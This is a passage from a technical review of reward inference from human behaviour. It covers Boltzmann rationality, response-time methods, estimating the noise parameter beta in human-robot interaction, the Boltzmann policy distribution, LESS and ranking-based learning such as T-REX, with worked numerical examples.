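If A also leads at every time in between, the first person prefers A. The second person's quick choices mostly favor B, which suggests that B wins by large margins and A by small ones. The condition fails for this person, so we can't tell from the data which option they prefer. A Boltzmann learner that ignored the times would infer the same preference for A in both people.

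The proof rests on a standard formula for an average:

average margin of A = ∫ [ P(A ahead by more than v) − P(B ahead by more than v) ] dv, over all v from 0 to infinity

Decisions made within a given time are those whose margin exceeds some size v. If A leads within every time limit, then it also leads among the decisions that exceed each margin size, so the average margin, counted as positive when it favors A, is not negative. The researcher doesn't need to know which time corresponds to which margin.

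Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also proved that the condition always identifies the right option if the noise is symmetric, as it is in the Boltzmann model. With enough data, a researcher who believes in that model therefore loses nothing by using the condition instead.

The method defines the preferred option as the one with the higher average utility, which can conflict with the random parameter model. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a person choosing between 1 for sure and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. The utility of a payoff x is x^a, and the exponent a varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4. The person takes the sure payment 60% of the time, yet the gamble's average utility is higher by 0.05. They conclude that someone who assumed symmetric noise would infer the wrong preference. But a random parameter model would treat the preference at the average exponent, 0.9, as typical, and at that exponent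 the person prefers the sure payment. The average utility also depends on the unit of money. If the unit is doubled, so that the payoffs become 0.5 and 10, the sure payment has the higher average utility by 0.06, although every choice stays the same.

### Testing the method on new choices

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two options that the person has never compared. Suppose the person chooses A over a reference option R in 80 of 100 trials, and B over R in 60 of 100. In half of the trials with A, noise raises A's momentary advantage over R above its true advantage, and these trials produce the 50 fastest choices of A. The response time of the 50th fastest choice therefore corresponds to A's true advantage. The same holds for B, so the person prefers A to B if the 50th fastest choice of A took less time than the 50th fastest choice of B. Average response times can't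 be used for this ranking because they mix the true advantage with the noise.

In the 2021 article, this method correctly predicted 80.7% of new choices between snacks. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani then tested it on gambles in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*. One data set had 960 choices from each of 60 people, and the other had 200 from each of 30. For each person, they used only the choices that involved one reference gamble to predict the rest. They compared the response-time method with models that put the noise in utility or in the risk parameter, and they ran each model with both the power utility formula given above and an exponential one. In a separate test, they predicted how often people would choose each gamble, which required the stronger assumption that the noise has the same shape for every pair. The table gives the results for the larger data set first.

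| Method | Choices predicted correctly | Average error in predicted frequency (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | 76%, 72% | 21, 26 |
| Noise in utility, power formula | 58%, 51% | 14, 40 |
| Noise in utility, exponential formula | 60%, 56% | 33, 31 |
| Noise in risk parameter, power formula | 55%, 59% | 38, 19 |
| Noise in risk parameter, exponential formula | 57%, 55% | 38, 20 |

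The response-time method was clearly the best at predicting which gamble people would choose, but it isn't clear how much of its advantage came from the response times. The other models describe each person's taste with a one-parameter utility formula, while the response-time method can rank the gambles in any order. A fairer test would compare it with a ranking based on how often the person chose each gamble over the reference, which also needs no utility formula.

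A different method predicted frequencies best in each data set. The random parameter models did well in the smaller one and badly in the larger one, so solving the problem that Apesteguia and Ballester identified does not guarantee good predictions. Like the taxi driver tests, all these tests measure only prediction.

*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer 2024, revised October 2026) extends the approach to a kind of systematic error, the push that a default option gives people's choices toward itself. Benkert and colleagues consider two defaults that push toward opposite options, and assume that both would push an indifferent person equally hard. Response times then reveal how many people really prefer each option. They tested this on an existing experiment that also included a version without a default. Their prediction came very close to the choices in that version and was more accurate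 than those of other methods. The result is encouraging for inference from biased choices, but the researchers knew what caused the bias and had a second, opposite bias to set against it.

Benkert and colleagues also explain when response times mislead. Almost anyone would instantly choose a trip to Paris plus one dollar over the trip alone, but would hesitate between Paris and Rome. The first choice is fast because the options are easy to compare, even though they differ in value by only a dollar. People may also decide some questions by instinct and others by reflection, and one group may find a question more confusing than another. A learner that treated every quick decision as a strong preference would get all these cases wrong.

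### From single choices to sequences

*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) builds response times into a Bayesian learner. Inferring rewards from response times is harder when the behavior is a long sequence of actions. The subjects in the gamble experiments faced each pair of options at least 20 times, and no choice affected the options they had later. A driver seldom meets the same situation that often, and each turn changes what comes next. A driver might also plan the whole route at the first junction and then make every later turn without hesitation. The speed of those later turns would reflect the earlier planning and be weak evidence of how much better each turn was than the alternative.

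The random parameter model also becomes ambiguous because it doesn't specify how long a taste lasts. If a driver's taste for scenery changes at every junction, each scenic turn is separate evidence. If it changes only between trips, all the scenic turns on a trip count as one choice, like the commuter's habit. Experiments with separate gambles don't show which assumption is right for driving.

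## Robots that estimate the noise level while they watch people

A robot that works around people can rarely calibrate β on known rewards first, because it keeps meeting new people and new situations. It can instead estimate β from the same behavior that it uses to infer the reward. Some roboticists also treat a low estimate as a warning that the robot's model of people is probably wrong, since it means that people seem to act almost at random under every reward the robot considers. In tests with people, using this warning reduced how often a robot learned something nobody meant to teach it. But a low estimate doesn't show what is wrong with the model, and a wrong model can also produce a high estimate.

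### What fixes the scale

Choices reveal only the product of β and the value gap, so a learner needs something else to tell the two apart.

One solution is to fix the size of the reward. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, study a robot arm that learns from people who guide it by hand. They describe the person's goal as a weighted sum of features and require the squares of the weights to add up to 1. Under the same restriction, a learner that assumes a wrong β̂ can infer the reverse of a driver's priorities. Estimating β avoids this error because β can then account for the scale of the reward.

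A known goal also fixes the scale of the reward. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) models people who want to reach a certain spot by the shortest route, with a cost equal to the distance walked. If distance is in meters, a step that adds half a meter to the trip is 0.7% as likely as a direct step at β = 10, and 98% as likely at β = 0.05.

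The third solution is to put a prior on the noise parameter and infer it from the data. Choi and Kim (2015) did this in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noting that earlier methods fixed the parameter and that their accuracy was sensitive to its value. But the data can't distinguish between combinations of reward and β that predict the same choices. If the prior makes a value gap of 1 with β = 2 three times as probable as a gap of 2 with β = 1, the odds stay at three to one however much the learner observes. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most current Bayesian IRL methods still require the designer to set β.

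### Updating the reward and β together

A learner that estimates both keeps a probability for every combination of a reward r and a β. It updates these probabilities after each action a in state s, as any Bayesian learner does:

new belief(r, β) ∝ P(a | s, r, β) × old belief(r, β)

Summing the joint probabilities over all values of β gives the robot's belief about the reward, and summing them over all rewards gives its belief about β.

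Suppose a robot watches someone who can step north, east, south or west. Its model allows two possible goals, a door to the north and a door to the east, and two possible values of β, 0.5 and 3. A step toward the goal is worth 1 and any other step is worth 0. Each of the four combinations of goal and β starts with probability 1/4.

A step south is a poor move toward either door. Its probability is 21.5% at β = 0.5 and 4.3% at β = 3, whichever door is the goal. The step therefore gives no evidence about the goal, but it lowers the robot's probability that β = 3 from 50% to 17%. The table shows how this affects what the robot infers from a later step east.

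| Steps south so far | Probability of β = 3 | Probability of the east door after one step east |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 83% |
| 1 | 17% | 70% |
| 2 | 4% | 64% |

A robot with β̂ fixed at 3 would be 95% sure of the east door in all three cases. The robot that estimates β can also regain its confidence. If the person takes two steps south and then four steps east, the probability of β = 3 rises back above one half.

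Slower learning can still end in a false belief. If the person is heading for a spot in the southeast that the robot doesn't know about, and alternates steps south and east, the robot assigns the east door a probability of 77% after two steps in each direction and 99% after ten. By then it has almost ruled out β = 3, so it treats the person as very noisy but is still nearly certain of the wrong goal.

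Real systems use longer lists of candidates. Fisac and colleagues use about ten values of β and let the belief about β drift back toward uniform between observations, so that older steps count less. For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues combine nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, with 19 sets of feature weights.

### A drone near people who change course

Fisac and colleagues use the estimated β to predict where a person will walk. A high estimate gives a narrow prediction, so a drone can pass close to the person's expected path. When the person does something unexpected, the estimate falls, the prediction widens, and the drone plans a new route. It accepts a route only if the predicted chance of a collision at each moment is at most 1%.

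One study recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. It compared a drone that estimated β with two that used fixed values of 0.05 and 10.

| Setting | Distance kept from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Clear path to a known goal | similar for all three | similar for all three |
| Detour around a coffee spill the drone doesn't know about | largest when estimating β | shortest when estimating β |
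| Two known goals, then an unknown one | similar for all three | several seconds shorter when estimating β |

The drone with β̂ = 0.05, whose model allows for almost any movement, came closer to people near the spill than the drone that estimated β, possibly because a very vague prediction makes every place look fairly safe. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in the 3.66-meter-square flight area, the chance of finding them in a given 0.3-meter square would be only 0.7%, below the drone's limit. A safety margin for the drone's own flight errors would raise this figure.

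The two fixed values are extremes, so the test doesn't show that estimating β is better than using a sensible fixed value. The people also couldn't react to the drone, because it flew only in the simulation. Fisac and colleagues used β to improve predictions, with the person's reward mostly known in advance. Bobu and colleagues tested whether estimating β also helps when the robot has to learn the reward.

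### Corrections that the robot cannot explain

In the first of three experiments by Bobu and colleagues, 12 people guided a robot arm that carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. It had no feature for keeping the cup away from people's bodies, which they might also want.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot's model include it? | What the robot inferred |
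|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | yes | high β and the right weights from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Avoid their own body | no | low β under all weights |
| Avoid their own body, from another starting position | no | high β for avoiding the laptop from some demonstrations, low β from others |
| Stay close to the table | yes | no clear answer from a single demonstration, the right weights from all 12 |

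The first two rows show the method working as intended. In the third, some paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot was confident in the wrong explanation.

The other two experiments used physical corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. The robot must respond at once, and updating every combination of weights and β would take too long. It therefore estimates β from the push alone:

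β̂ = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The push has dimension k, and λ is the assumed penalty on effort. If k/(2λ) is 1 and the person's squared effort is 4, β̂ is 2 when a squared effort of 3.5 would have been enough, and 0.29 when 0.5 would have been enough. Someone who wants the cup lower will push it straight down and waste little effort. Someone who twists the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but most of that effort doesn't change the cup's height, so β̂ is low.

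The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the push concerns a feature in its model, then multiplies its usual change in the weights by this probability. To find out which values of β̂ are typical, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 more people to make one correction at a time. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot's model included the relevant feature. Corrections meant for a missing feature also shifted features that the model did include, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned wrong weights for the included features.

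A third group of 12 people corrected a robot that learned as it moved. The robot carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks its reward model lacked the feature that needed correcting. In those tasks, the robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001), and its weights changed less. When the model included the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β, but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

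Those ratings reflect what the method can do. A robot that doesn't know about the cup's angle avoids drawing a false conclusion about the cup's height, but it still can't learn to keep the cup upright. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with a low β could stop and ask for clarification, or dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing it would be a bad choice if the person was trying to prevent a danger missing from the robot's model.

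### What a low β can mean

Suppose that the river road is worth 1 more to a commuter than the highway, and that the learner knows this. The commuter takes the river road on 62% of mornings, so the learner estimates a β of about 0.5. At least three kinds of commuter would behave this way:

- one who is careless and has a true β of 0.5
- one with a β of 2 whose app wrongly reports on three mornings in ten that the river road is closed
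- one with a β of 2 who drops off a child at a school on the highway on three mornings in ten

The estimate of β is the same for all three, but the learner should respond differently to each. For the careless commuter, it only needs more data. For the second, it needs a model of the false belief, and for the third, it needs a new reward feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish an error in the reward model from an error in the Boltzmann model.

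The table test shows how easily the two get mixed up. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path went straight down and then stayed just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural, so the robot treated their demonstrations as noisy even though its model included the feature they cared about.

A consistent bias may produce no warning. If the app reports every morning that the river road is closed, the commuter always takes the highway. A learner that doesn't know which road the commuter prefers will infer a strong preference for the highway and the highest β on its list. The commuter's choices are consistent because of the app's report, not because of the preference that the learner infers.

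Bobu and colleagues consider this kind of failure the biggest limitation of their method. The more rewards a robot considers, the more likely one of them is to fit the behavior by accident. They recommend collecting more varied data, since a false explanation is less likely to fit in many different situations. This would have helped with the laptop, because people who started elsewhere avoided their own bodies but not the laptop. More varied data would not help with an app that is wrong about the same road every day.

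### A β for every person or state

A single β can also hide differences between people. In the laptop test, the most likely β was 100 after one careful demonstration but only about 1 after all 12, because two people had come too close to the laptop. A separate β for each person would keep the two careless demonstrations from weakening the evidence from the other ten.

Some methods assign noise levels instead of estimating them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes a baseline that sets each demonstrator's β from a declared level of error, then fits one shared reward. If the declared levels are wrong relative to one another, the inferred reward can be wrong too.

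*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* estimates from data how β differs between people. It assumes that β is a known function of a person's characteristics plus a weighted sum of other known functions, and it learns the weights together with the reward. For example, β might be 1 + γ × experience, where γ is learned. If novices with zero experience prefer the better of two answers 73% of the time and people with one year of experience do so 88% of the time, the reward gap is 1 and γ is 1. Defining a novice's β as 1 fixes the scale of the reward. If the learned part could also include a constant, the scale would not be fixed, because the learner could double every β and halve every reward without changing the predicted choices. The learner alternates between improving its estimates of the reward and of β, and the proof that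 this converges requires a starting point close to the true values.

People may also be more careful in some states than in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces β with a function of the state:

P(path) ∝ exp( −Σ β(s) · cost(s) ), where the sum runs over the states on the path

Both β(s) and cost(s) are weighted sums of the same features. The formula multiplies them, so swapping their weights doesn't change any prediction. A driver who keeps taking narrow lanes might either not mind them or not be paying attention to them.

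Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share the same costs but are careless in different places, and to infer the costs from what their behavior has in common. If everyone is careless in the same places, this method cannot distinguish their carelessness from the costs. Lerner recovered the correct weights in a small simulated grid and planned further tests, including some with recordings of 88 people playing the cooking game Overcooked, but did not run most of them.

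### Evidence from outside the behavior

Since behavior can't show whether someone is indifferent or inattentive, some methods published in 2026 look for other evidence. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* relies on a language model that estimates the probability D that a person's choice between two answers was biased. It then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, β is 0.98 for a choice with a 10% probability of bias and 0.02 for one with 90%. D depends on the answer the person chose and not just on the question, so someone who avoids a common trap keeps a high β. The method needs some questions with known answers to choose k and t.

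*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. If a feature's β is zero, the demonstrations carry no information about that feature's weight. The robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than it would expect if the person were paying attention to them, then names those features and asks the person for new demonstrations. When it combines the two sets, it assigns the named features a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the original ones, and does the reverse for all other features.

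Twelve people tested this on a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, the score of its learned reward rose by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without saying why, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed what it had learned so far.

Much of this difference came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without the separate values of β, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When Merker and colleagues used the separate values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. People mostly reported concentrating on the feature that the robot named, which supports the assumed values of β. But the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether it can find neglected features in real people's demonstrations.

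*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the same idea to comparisons. Before each question, the robot chooses which features the person should attend to and can set β to zero for the others. The robot is still assuming that the person attends to the features it chose. If it asks which of two paths keeps a better distance from the laptop, and someone picks the faster one out of impatience, the robot will attribute the choice to distance from the laptop.

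## Replacements for Boltzmann noise tested on human behavior

Researchers can replace the Boltzmann formula instead of adjusting β. One replacement treats a person's choices as linked, so that a repeated mistake becomes predictable. Another doesn't count near-identical routes as separate options. Both predicted human choices better than the Boltzmann model did. But in tests of the first, the model was given the reward, so its better predictions don't show that it would infer rewards more accurately.

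### Four days on the slower route

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the shortest and is worth 5, route A is worth 4, and route C is worth 1. The person takes route A for four days. At β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives route B a probability of 72% on the fifth day, the same as on the first. A learner that could change the reward would conclude that the person prefers A, but the reward is known here, so the model cannot account for the habit.

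Laidlaw and Dragan start from the version of the Boltzmann model for whole paths, or trajectories:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp( β · Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) )

A single random policy, called the maximum-entropy policy, produces exactly this distribution. The probability of the next action is the probability of the history plus that action, divided by the probability of the history alone. Both are products of one-step probabilities, so the earlier factors cancel, leaving only the policy's probability of that action in the current state. Given the current state, the person's past behavior therefore doesn't help predict what they will do next.

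Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to policies instead:

P(π) ∝ exp( β · J(π) )

J(π) is the expected discounted reward from following policy π. In this model, the *Boltzmann policy distribution*, a person draws one policy and keeps it. Each observed action makes the policies that favor it more probable, and the prediction averages over all policies:

P(aₜ | history, sₜ) = ∫ π(aₜ | sₜ) · p(π | history) dπ

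The table shows the predictions for route A at β = 1, assuming every mixture of the three routes has equal weight before the reward is considered.

| Days on route A so far | Boltzmann model | Policy distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 35% |
| 1 | 27% | 52% |
| 2 | 27% | 62% |
| 4 | 27% | 73% |

The same β produces different choice probabilities in the two models. On the first day, the best route has a probability of 46% under the policy distribution and 72% under the Boltzmann model, because most of the policies the distribution includes mix the routes. A β fitted under one model therefore can't be used in the other.

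### How to compute a distribution over policies

No program can list infinitely many policies, so Laidlaw and Dragan use a neural network that takes a state and a vector z and returns action probabilities. Each z defines one policy, and drawing z from a normal distribution gives a random policy. They used a z with two numbers in a small grid and one with 1,000 in a video game.

They train the network to bring its distribution close to the target, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the same as maximizing

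average of β · J(π) + entropy of the distribution over policies

The first term favors policies that earn a lot, and the second favors variety. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can improve the first term, but the entropy is too hard to calculate. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore rewrite it as a constant minus the divergence from a *base distribution* of random policies. They estimate this divergence with a *discriminator*, a second network that learns to tell the first network's policies from random ones. An ideal discriminator's score d(π) is the log of how much more likely the first network is to produce π than the base distribution is, so its average score equals the divergence. The first network then maximizes

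average of β · J(π) − d(π)

A policy scores higher if its return is high and lower if a discriminator can easily distinguish it from a random policy. The discriminator receives only ten states and actions from each policy, because with more it could distinguish them too easily and training became unstable.

The base distribution describes how common each policy is before taking the reward into account. It draws the action probabilities in each state independently from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1. Its parameter α sets how consistent people are assumed to be. At α = 1 every mixture of actions is equally common, while a small α favors policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. Suppose a state has six possible actions and someone has taken one of them once. Under the base distribution alone, the chance that they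 repeat it on their next visit to that state is 55% at α = 0.2 and 29% at α = 1, compared with 17% for random guessing. The main experiments used α = 0.2.

Laidlaw and Dragan tried two ways of updating the predictions as a person acts. The first, *mean-field variational inference*, approximates the belief about z with a separate normal distribution for each number in z. This is slow and can't represent two distinct explanations of the same behavior. The second predicts actions without computing a belief about z. It samples 50,000 policies, records one trajectory from each, and trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action from everything before it.

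### Predicting people in a cooking game

The first test used simulated people who walk around an obstacle to pick apples and carry them back to a basket. Each person has a usual direction for each leg and follows it between 50% and 100% of the time. The score was the *cross-entropy*, the average −log of the probability that a model gives to the action taken, so lower is better. The policy distribution scored better than the Boltzmann model at every level of consistency and predicted the most consistent people especially well. Part of its advantage did not depend on people having a usual direction. Even when they chose their direction at random, it scored better because they never turned back halfway, while the Boltzmann model still gave some probability to turning back.

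Laidlaw and Dragan then compared the models on recordings of people playing the cooking game Overcooked in pairs, in three kitchen layouts. The benchmark was an imitation model trained on other recordings of people in the same kitchens. The Boltzmann model was no better than random guessing in any layout, and neither was a policy trained to play optimally with itself. The policy distribution with the transformer did nearly as well as imitation without any human training data, and it adapted within a single episode of about three minutes. Mean-field inference and the transformer with α = 1 both did worse.

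The comparison with random guessing makes the Boltzmann model look worse than it is. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing. An episode has about 1,200 steps of about 0.15 seconds each, which is too short for most people to make a new decision. A model based on people pursuing reward is unlikely to predict so many "stay" actions.

An appendix repeats the comparison without the stay actions. The Boltzmann model predicts people better there than it does on all actions, but the policy distribution and imitation still beat it. The appendix also tests a transformer trained on random policies, with no information about the reward. This transformer rivals the policy distribution on all actions but predicts poorly when the stay actions are removed. The comparison without stay actions is therefore better evidence that the policy distribution captures how people pursue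 the game's goal.

The test also used β = 10 for both models. Laidlaw and Dragan chose this value because noisier settings earned almost nothing in the game. They did not fit it to the players' behavior. Since β = 0 is random guessing, fitting β could only have helped the Boltzmann model on these data. Even with a fitted β, the model would still have predicted the same action each time a player returned to a state, however often the player had done something else there.

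Good predictions also don't prove that people's real policies are among those the network can produce. When z had only 100 numbers, the transformer predicted people as well as before, but even the value of z that best fitted the human data predicted them less well than the transformer did. Laidlaw and Dragan are unsure why and suggest that the transformer may be good at predicting behavior unlike its training data.

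### Cooperating with a simulated partner

In the last test, Laidlaw and Dragan trained robot players to cooperate with partners drawn from each model, then paired them with a stand-in for a human, a network that imitated recordings held back from training. Earlier research had found that scores with such a stand-in correlate well with scores with real people.

In all three kitchens, robots trained with the policy distribution earned more than those trained with the Boltzmann model. They approached but did not always match the performance of robots trained with an imitation model.

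However, robots that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as robots that could not. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest this may be because policies with memory are harder to train. But the result does not show whether the benefit came from adapting to a particular partner, which is the model's main claimed advantage, or from practicing with many different partners.

### What would make it hard to infer rewards

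The reward was known in all these tests. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behavior when the reward is known, it can't recover the correct reward from behavior alone. They expected their model to do better but left testing this to future work. In 2024 Lerner still wrote about what such models could make possible "if successful". As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that uses the policy distribution to infer rewards.

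Their argument is too strong, because a Boltzmann learner can badly misjudge how often people err and still identify the best action, as long as people choose that action most often. Predicting people's actions better doesn't guarantee inferring a better reward either. For example, Kim and colleagues' method predicted actions better than standard IRL but inferred fairly similar rewards.

To infer a reward, a learner needs the probability of the whole observed sequence under each candidate reward. The transformer could supply this, since multiplying its predictions for successive actions gives that probability. But the predictions would have to be extremely accurate, because over 1,200 steps, an average error of 0.01 in the log probability of each action changes the odds between two rewards by a factor of about 160,000.

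This would also take a lot of computation. In Overcooked, training the network for one known reward took 500 rounds of 100,000 game steps, or 50 million steps. Repeating this for 1,000 candidate rewards, the number in Ghosal and colleagues' grids, would take 50 billion steps. A single network that took the reward as an input might avoid the repeated training, but it would be harder to train.

Even with perfect computation, one person's behavior would reveal only so much. After enough observations the learner knows the person's policy π almost exactly, and the odds between two rewards r and r′ settle at

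prior odds × p(π | r) / p(π | r′)

In the earlier example of the commuter's habit, a Boltzmann learner assigned a 98% probability to the commuter preferring the river road after four mornings on it. A learner that uses the policy distribution with α = 0.2 would assign 71%, and more mornings on the river road could not raise that above 73%.

This limit is useful if the commuter's app wrongly reports every morning that the river road is closed. The learner still favors the wrong reward, but it never assigns more than 73% probability to the commuter preferring the highway. The limit no longer prevents overconfidence when many people share the same bias, because the model treats each person's policy as an independent draw. After observing five commuters with the same faulty app for long enough, the learner assigns about 99% probability to them preferring the highway.

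The model also assumes that people don't improve. If someone takes route A for four days, discovers route B and takes it for the next four, the order makes no difference to the prediction for the ninth day. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies an observer who knows only that a learner's average loss compared with the best choice shrinks toward zero. It proves that the observer can learn which action is best by copying the learner's latest action, but that no method can guarantee the observer will also learn how much better that action is. The observer can recover the sizes of the rewards if the learner's behavior approaches a Boltzmann policy with a known β and the sum of the rewards is known.

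### Learning to guess the goal from examples

A learner could avoid calculating these probabilities by training on examples of behavior paired with the reward that motivated it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes this approach with behavior that may be suboptimal in any way. The policy distribution could supply simulated examples for many different rewards, though the learner would then inherit any mistakes in the model.

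In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant with simulated people in a similar way. The assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ structures. It learns to predict the plan from the builder's actions. To choose a simulated builder for training, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with real players. The table shows four of the models, with cross-entropy measured on people building alone.

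| Model of the builder | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, approximately Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planning for maximum reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | n/a | 80% |

The game has more than 20,000 possible actions, so guessing uniformly among them would score about 10, and the approximately Boltzmann model did worse. Its poor score might reflect its training method as well as the Boltzmann assumption, since the planning model also pursued the known reward and did much better. The policy distribution was not among the eight.

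The final assistant trained with a simulated human that combined imitation and planning. Real players needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert. This is good evidence that an assistant can infer real people's goals after practicing with a realistic simulation. But the simulation needed recordings of five people playing the same game, and the policy distribution is designed to work without such recordings.

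### Counting similar routes as one option

The Boltzmann model also goes wrong when some options are nearly the same. Pitis gives the example of a language model that chooses among 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The Boltzmann formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the other answer 9%.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, point out that robots face this problem constantly, because between any two paths there are countless others that differ only slightly. Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by the number of similar trajectories:

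P(ξ) ∝ exp( R(ξ) ) / Σ similarity(ξ, ξ′), where the sum runs over all trajectories ξ′

R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward. Similarity depends on the trajectories' features, such as their distance from an obstacle, and falls along a bell curve as those features differ more. If three identical trajectories pass an obstacle on the right and one passes on the left, each trajectory on the right gets a third of its usual weight. When no two trajectories are similar, LESS is the same as the Boltzmann model.

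The width of the bell curve determines what counts as similar. Bobu and colleagues use the curves to estimate how densely the trajectories are packed, and choose the width that makes a sample of trajectories most likely under that estimate. Taken literally, their formula would make the width zero, because each trajectory is perfectly similar to itself and a narrower curve has a higher peak. Leaving each trajectory out of the sum that estimates its own density avoids this.

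LESS was tested on 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. One group chose between a path to the left of an obstacle, an equally long path to the right, and a clearly worse path that served as the check. In this group, 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people had two extra paths on the right, similar to the original right-hand path. LESS predicts that the extra paths won't change how people choose a side, so the share going left should stay at 47.5%. The Boltzmann model predicts that it will fall to 23%. The observed share was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4).

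The evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest. Both predictions depend on the 47.5%, which comes from only 40 people, but the test treats it as exact. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the p-value against the Boltzmann model to about 0.08. Neither model predicted that people would favor one of the three right-hand paths over the others.

Counting similar paths as separate options can also distort the inferred reward. Suppose a person has no preference between left and right and goes left half the time. With one path on the left and three on the right, a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that the left path is worth 1.1 more than each path on the right, because equal rewards would predict going left only a quarter of the time. More data would make the learner more certain of this false preference.

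A single choice can also mislead the Boltzmann learner. If left is worth either 1 more or 1 less than right, with equal prior probabilities, the learner assigns 81% probability to a preference for left after seeing the person go left, but only 63% to a preference for right after seeing the person go right. Under LESS, both probabilities are 73%.

In simulations with eight rewards and 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, Bobu and colleagues found that each learner inferred rewards better when its model matched the demonstrator's. The case for LESS therefore depends on whether people choose as LESS predicts. When the simulated demonstrators followed LESS but judged similarity partly by features the robot didn't know about, the LESS learner still did better than the Boltzmann learner.

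Bobu and colleagues then collected demonstrations from 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a mug. A program can't sum over every possible movement of the arm, so it compares each demonstration with a random sample of movements. The researchers repeated the inference with ten different samples to see how much the result changed. With one demonstration of keeping the mug away from a laptop, results were more consistent under LESS than under the Boltzmann model for samples of 10, 30 or 100 movements. For samples of 300 or 1,000, the difference was not significant.

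When the learner used all 12 demonstrations together, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues think this is because a few unusual demonstrations dominated its results whichever sample it used, which would make the inferred rewards stable but not necessarily right. Nobody knew these people's true rewards, so the test can't show which model inferred them more accurately.

LESS still treats every choice as independent, so it would count a commuter's habit as many separate decisions. The policy distribution corrects this but has its own counting problem, because the base distribution determines how many policies of each kind there are.

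Another way to handle similar options is to put them into groups. In the *nested logit* model, which Pitis recommends for such cases, a person first chooses a group and then an option within it. The value of a group is

(1/β_group) · log Σ exp( β_group · Q(a) ), where the sum runs over the options a in the group

With β_group = 10 and a coefficient of 1 for choosing between groups, the ten paraphrases together get 56% instead of 91%. This method requires deciding in advance which options belong together. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) instead uses one β for a person's overall plan and another for the movements that carry it out, so a person can choose a good plan but execute it clumsily, or the reverse.

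## Learning from rankings of suboptimal demonstrations

A learner given a ranking of demonstrations can fit the reward to that ranking without assuming how close any demonstrator came to the best possible behavior. It can learn even when every demonstration is bad. In simulated robots and video games, such learners often did much better than the best demonstration they were given. Rankings still require a noise model, but it now describes whoever does the ranking instead of the demonstrator. A method that generates its own rankings brings back the assumption that the demonstrator is usually right.

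### What three poor demonstrations can show

Suppose a beginner steers a walking robot that can cover any whole number of meters from 0 to 10. In three attempts, the robot covers 1, 2 and 3 meters. A Boltzmann learner that assumes β̂ = 1 and a reward of w per meter infers that w is about −0.38, because someone who valued distance would rarely cover so little. A robot that maximized this reward would stand still.

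Now suppose the beginner adds that the third attempt was the best and the first the worst. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method for such data called T-REX. It looks for the reward that minimizes

loss = −Σ log[ exp R(better) / (exp R(better) + exp R(worse)) ], where the sum runs over all ranked pairs

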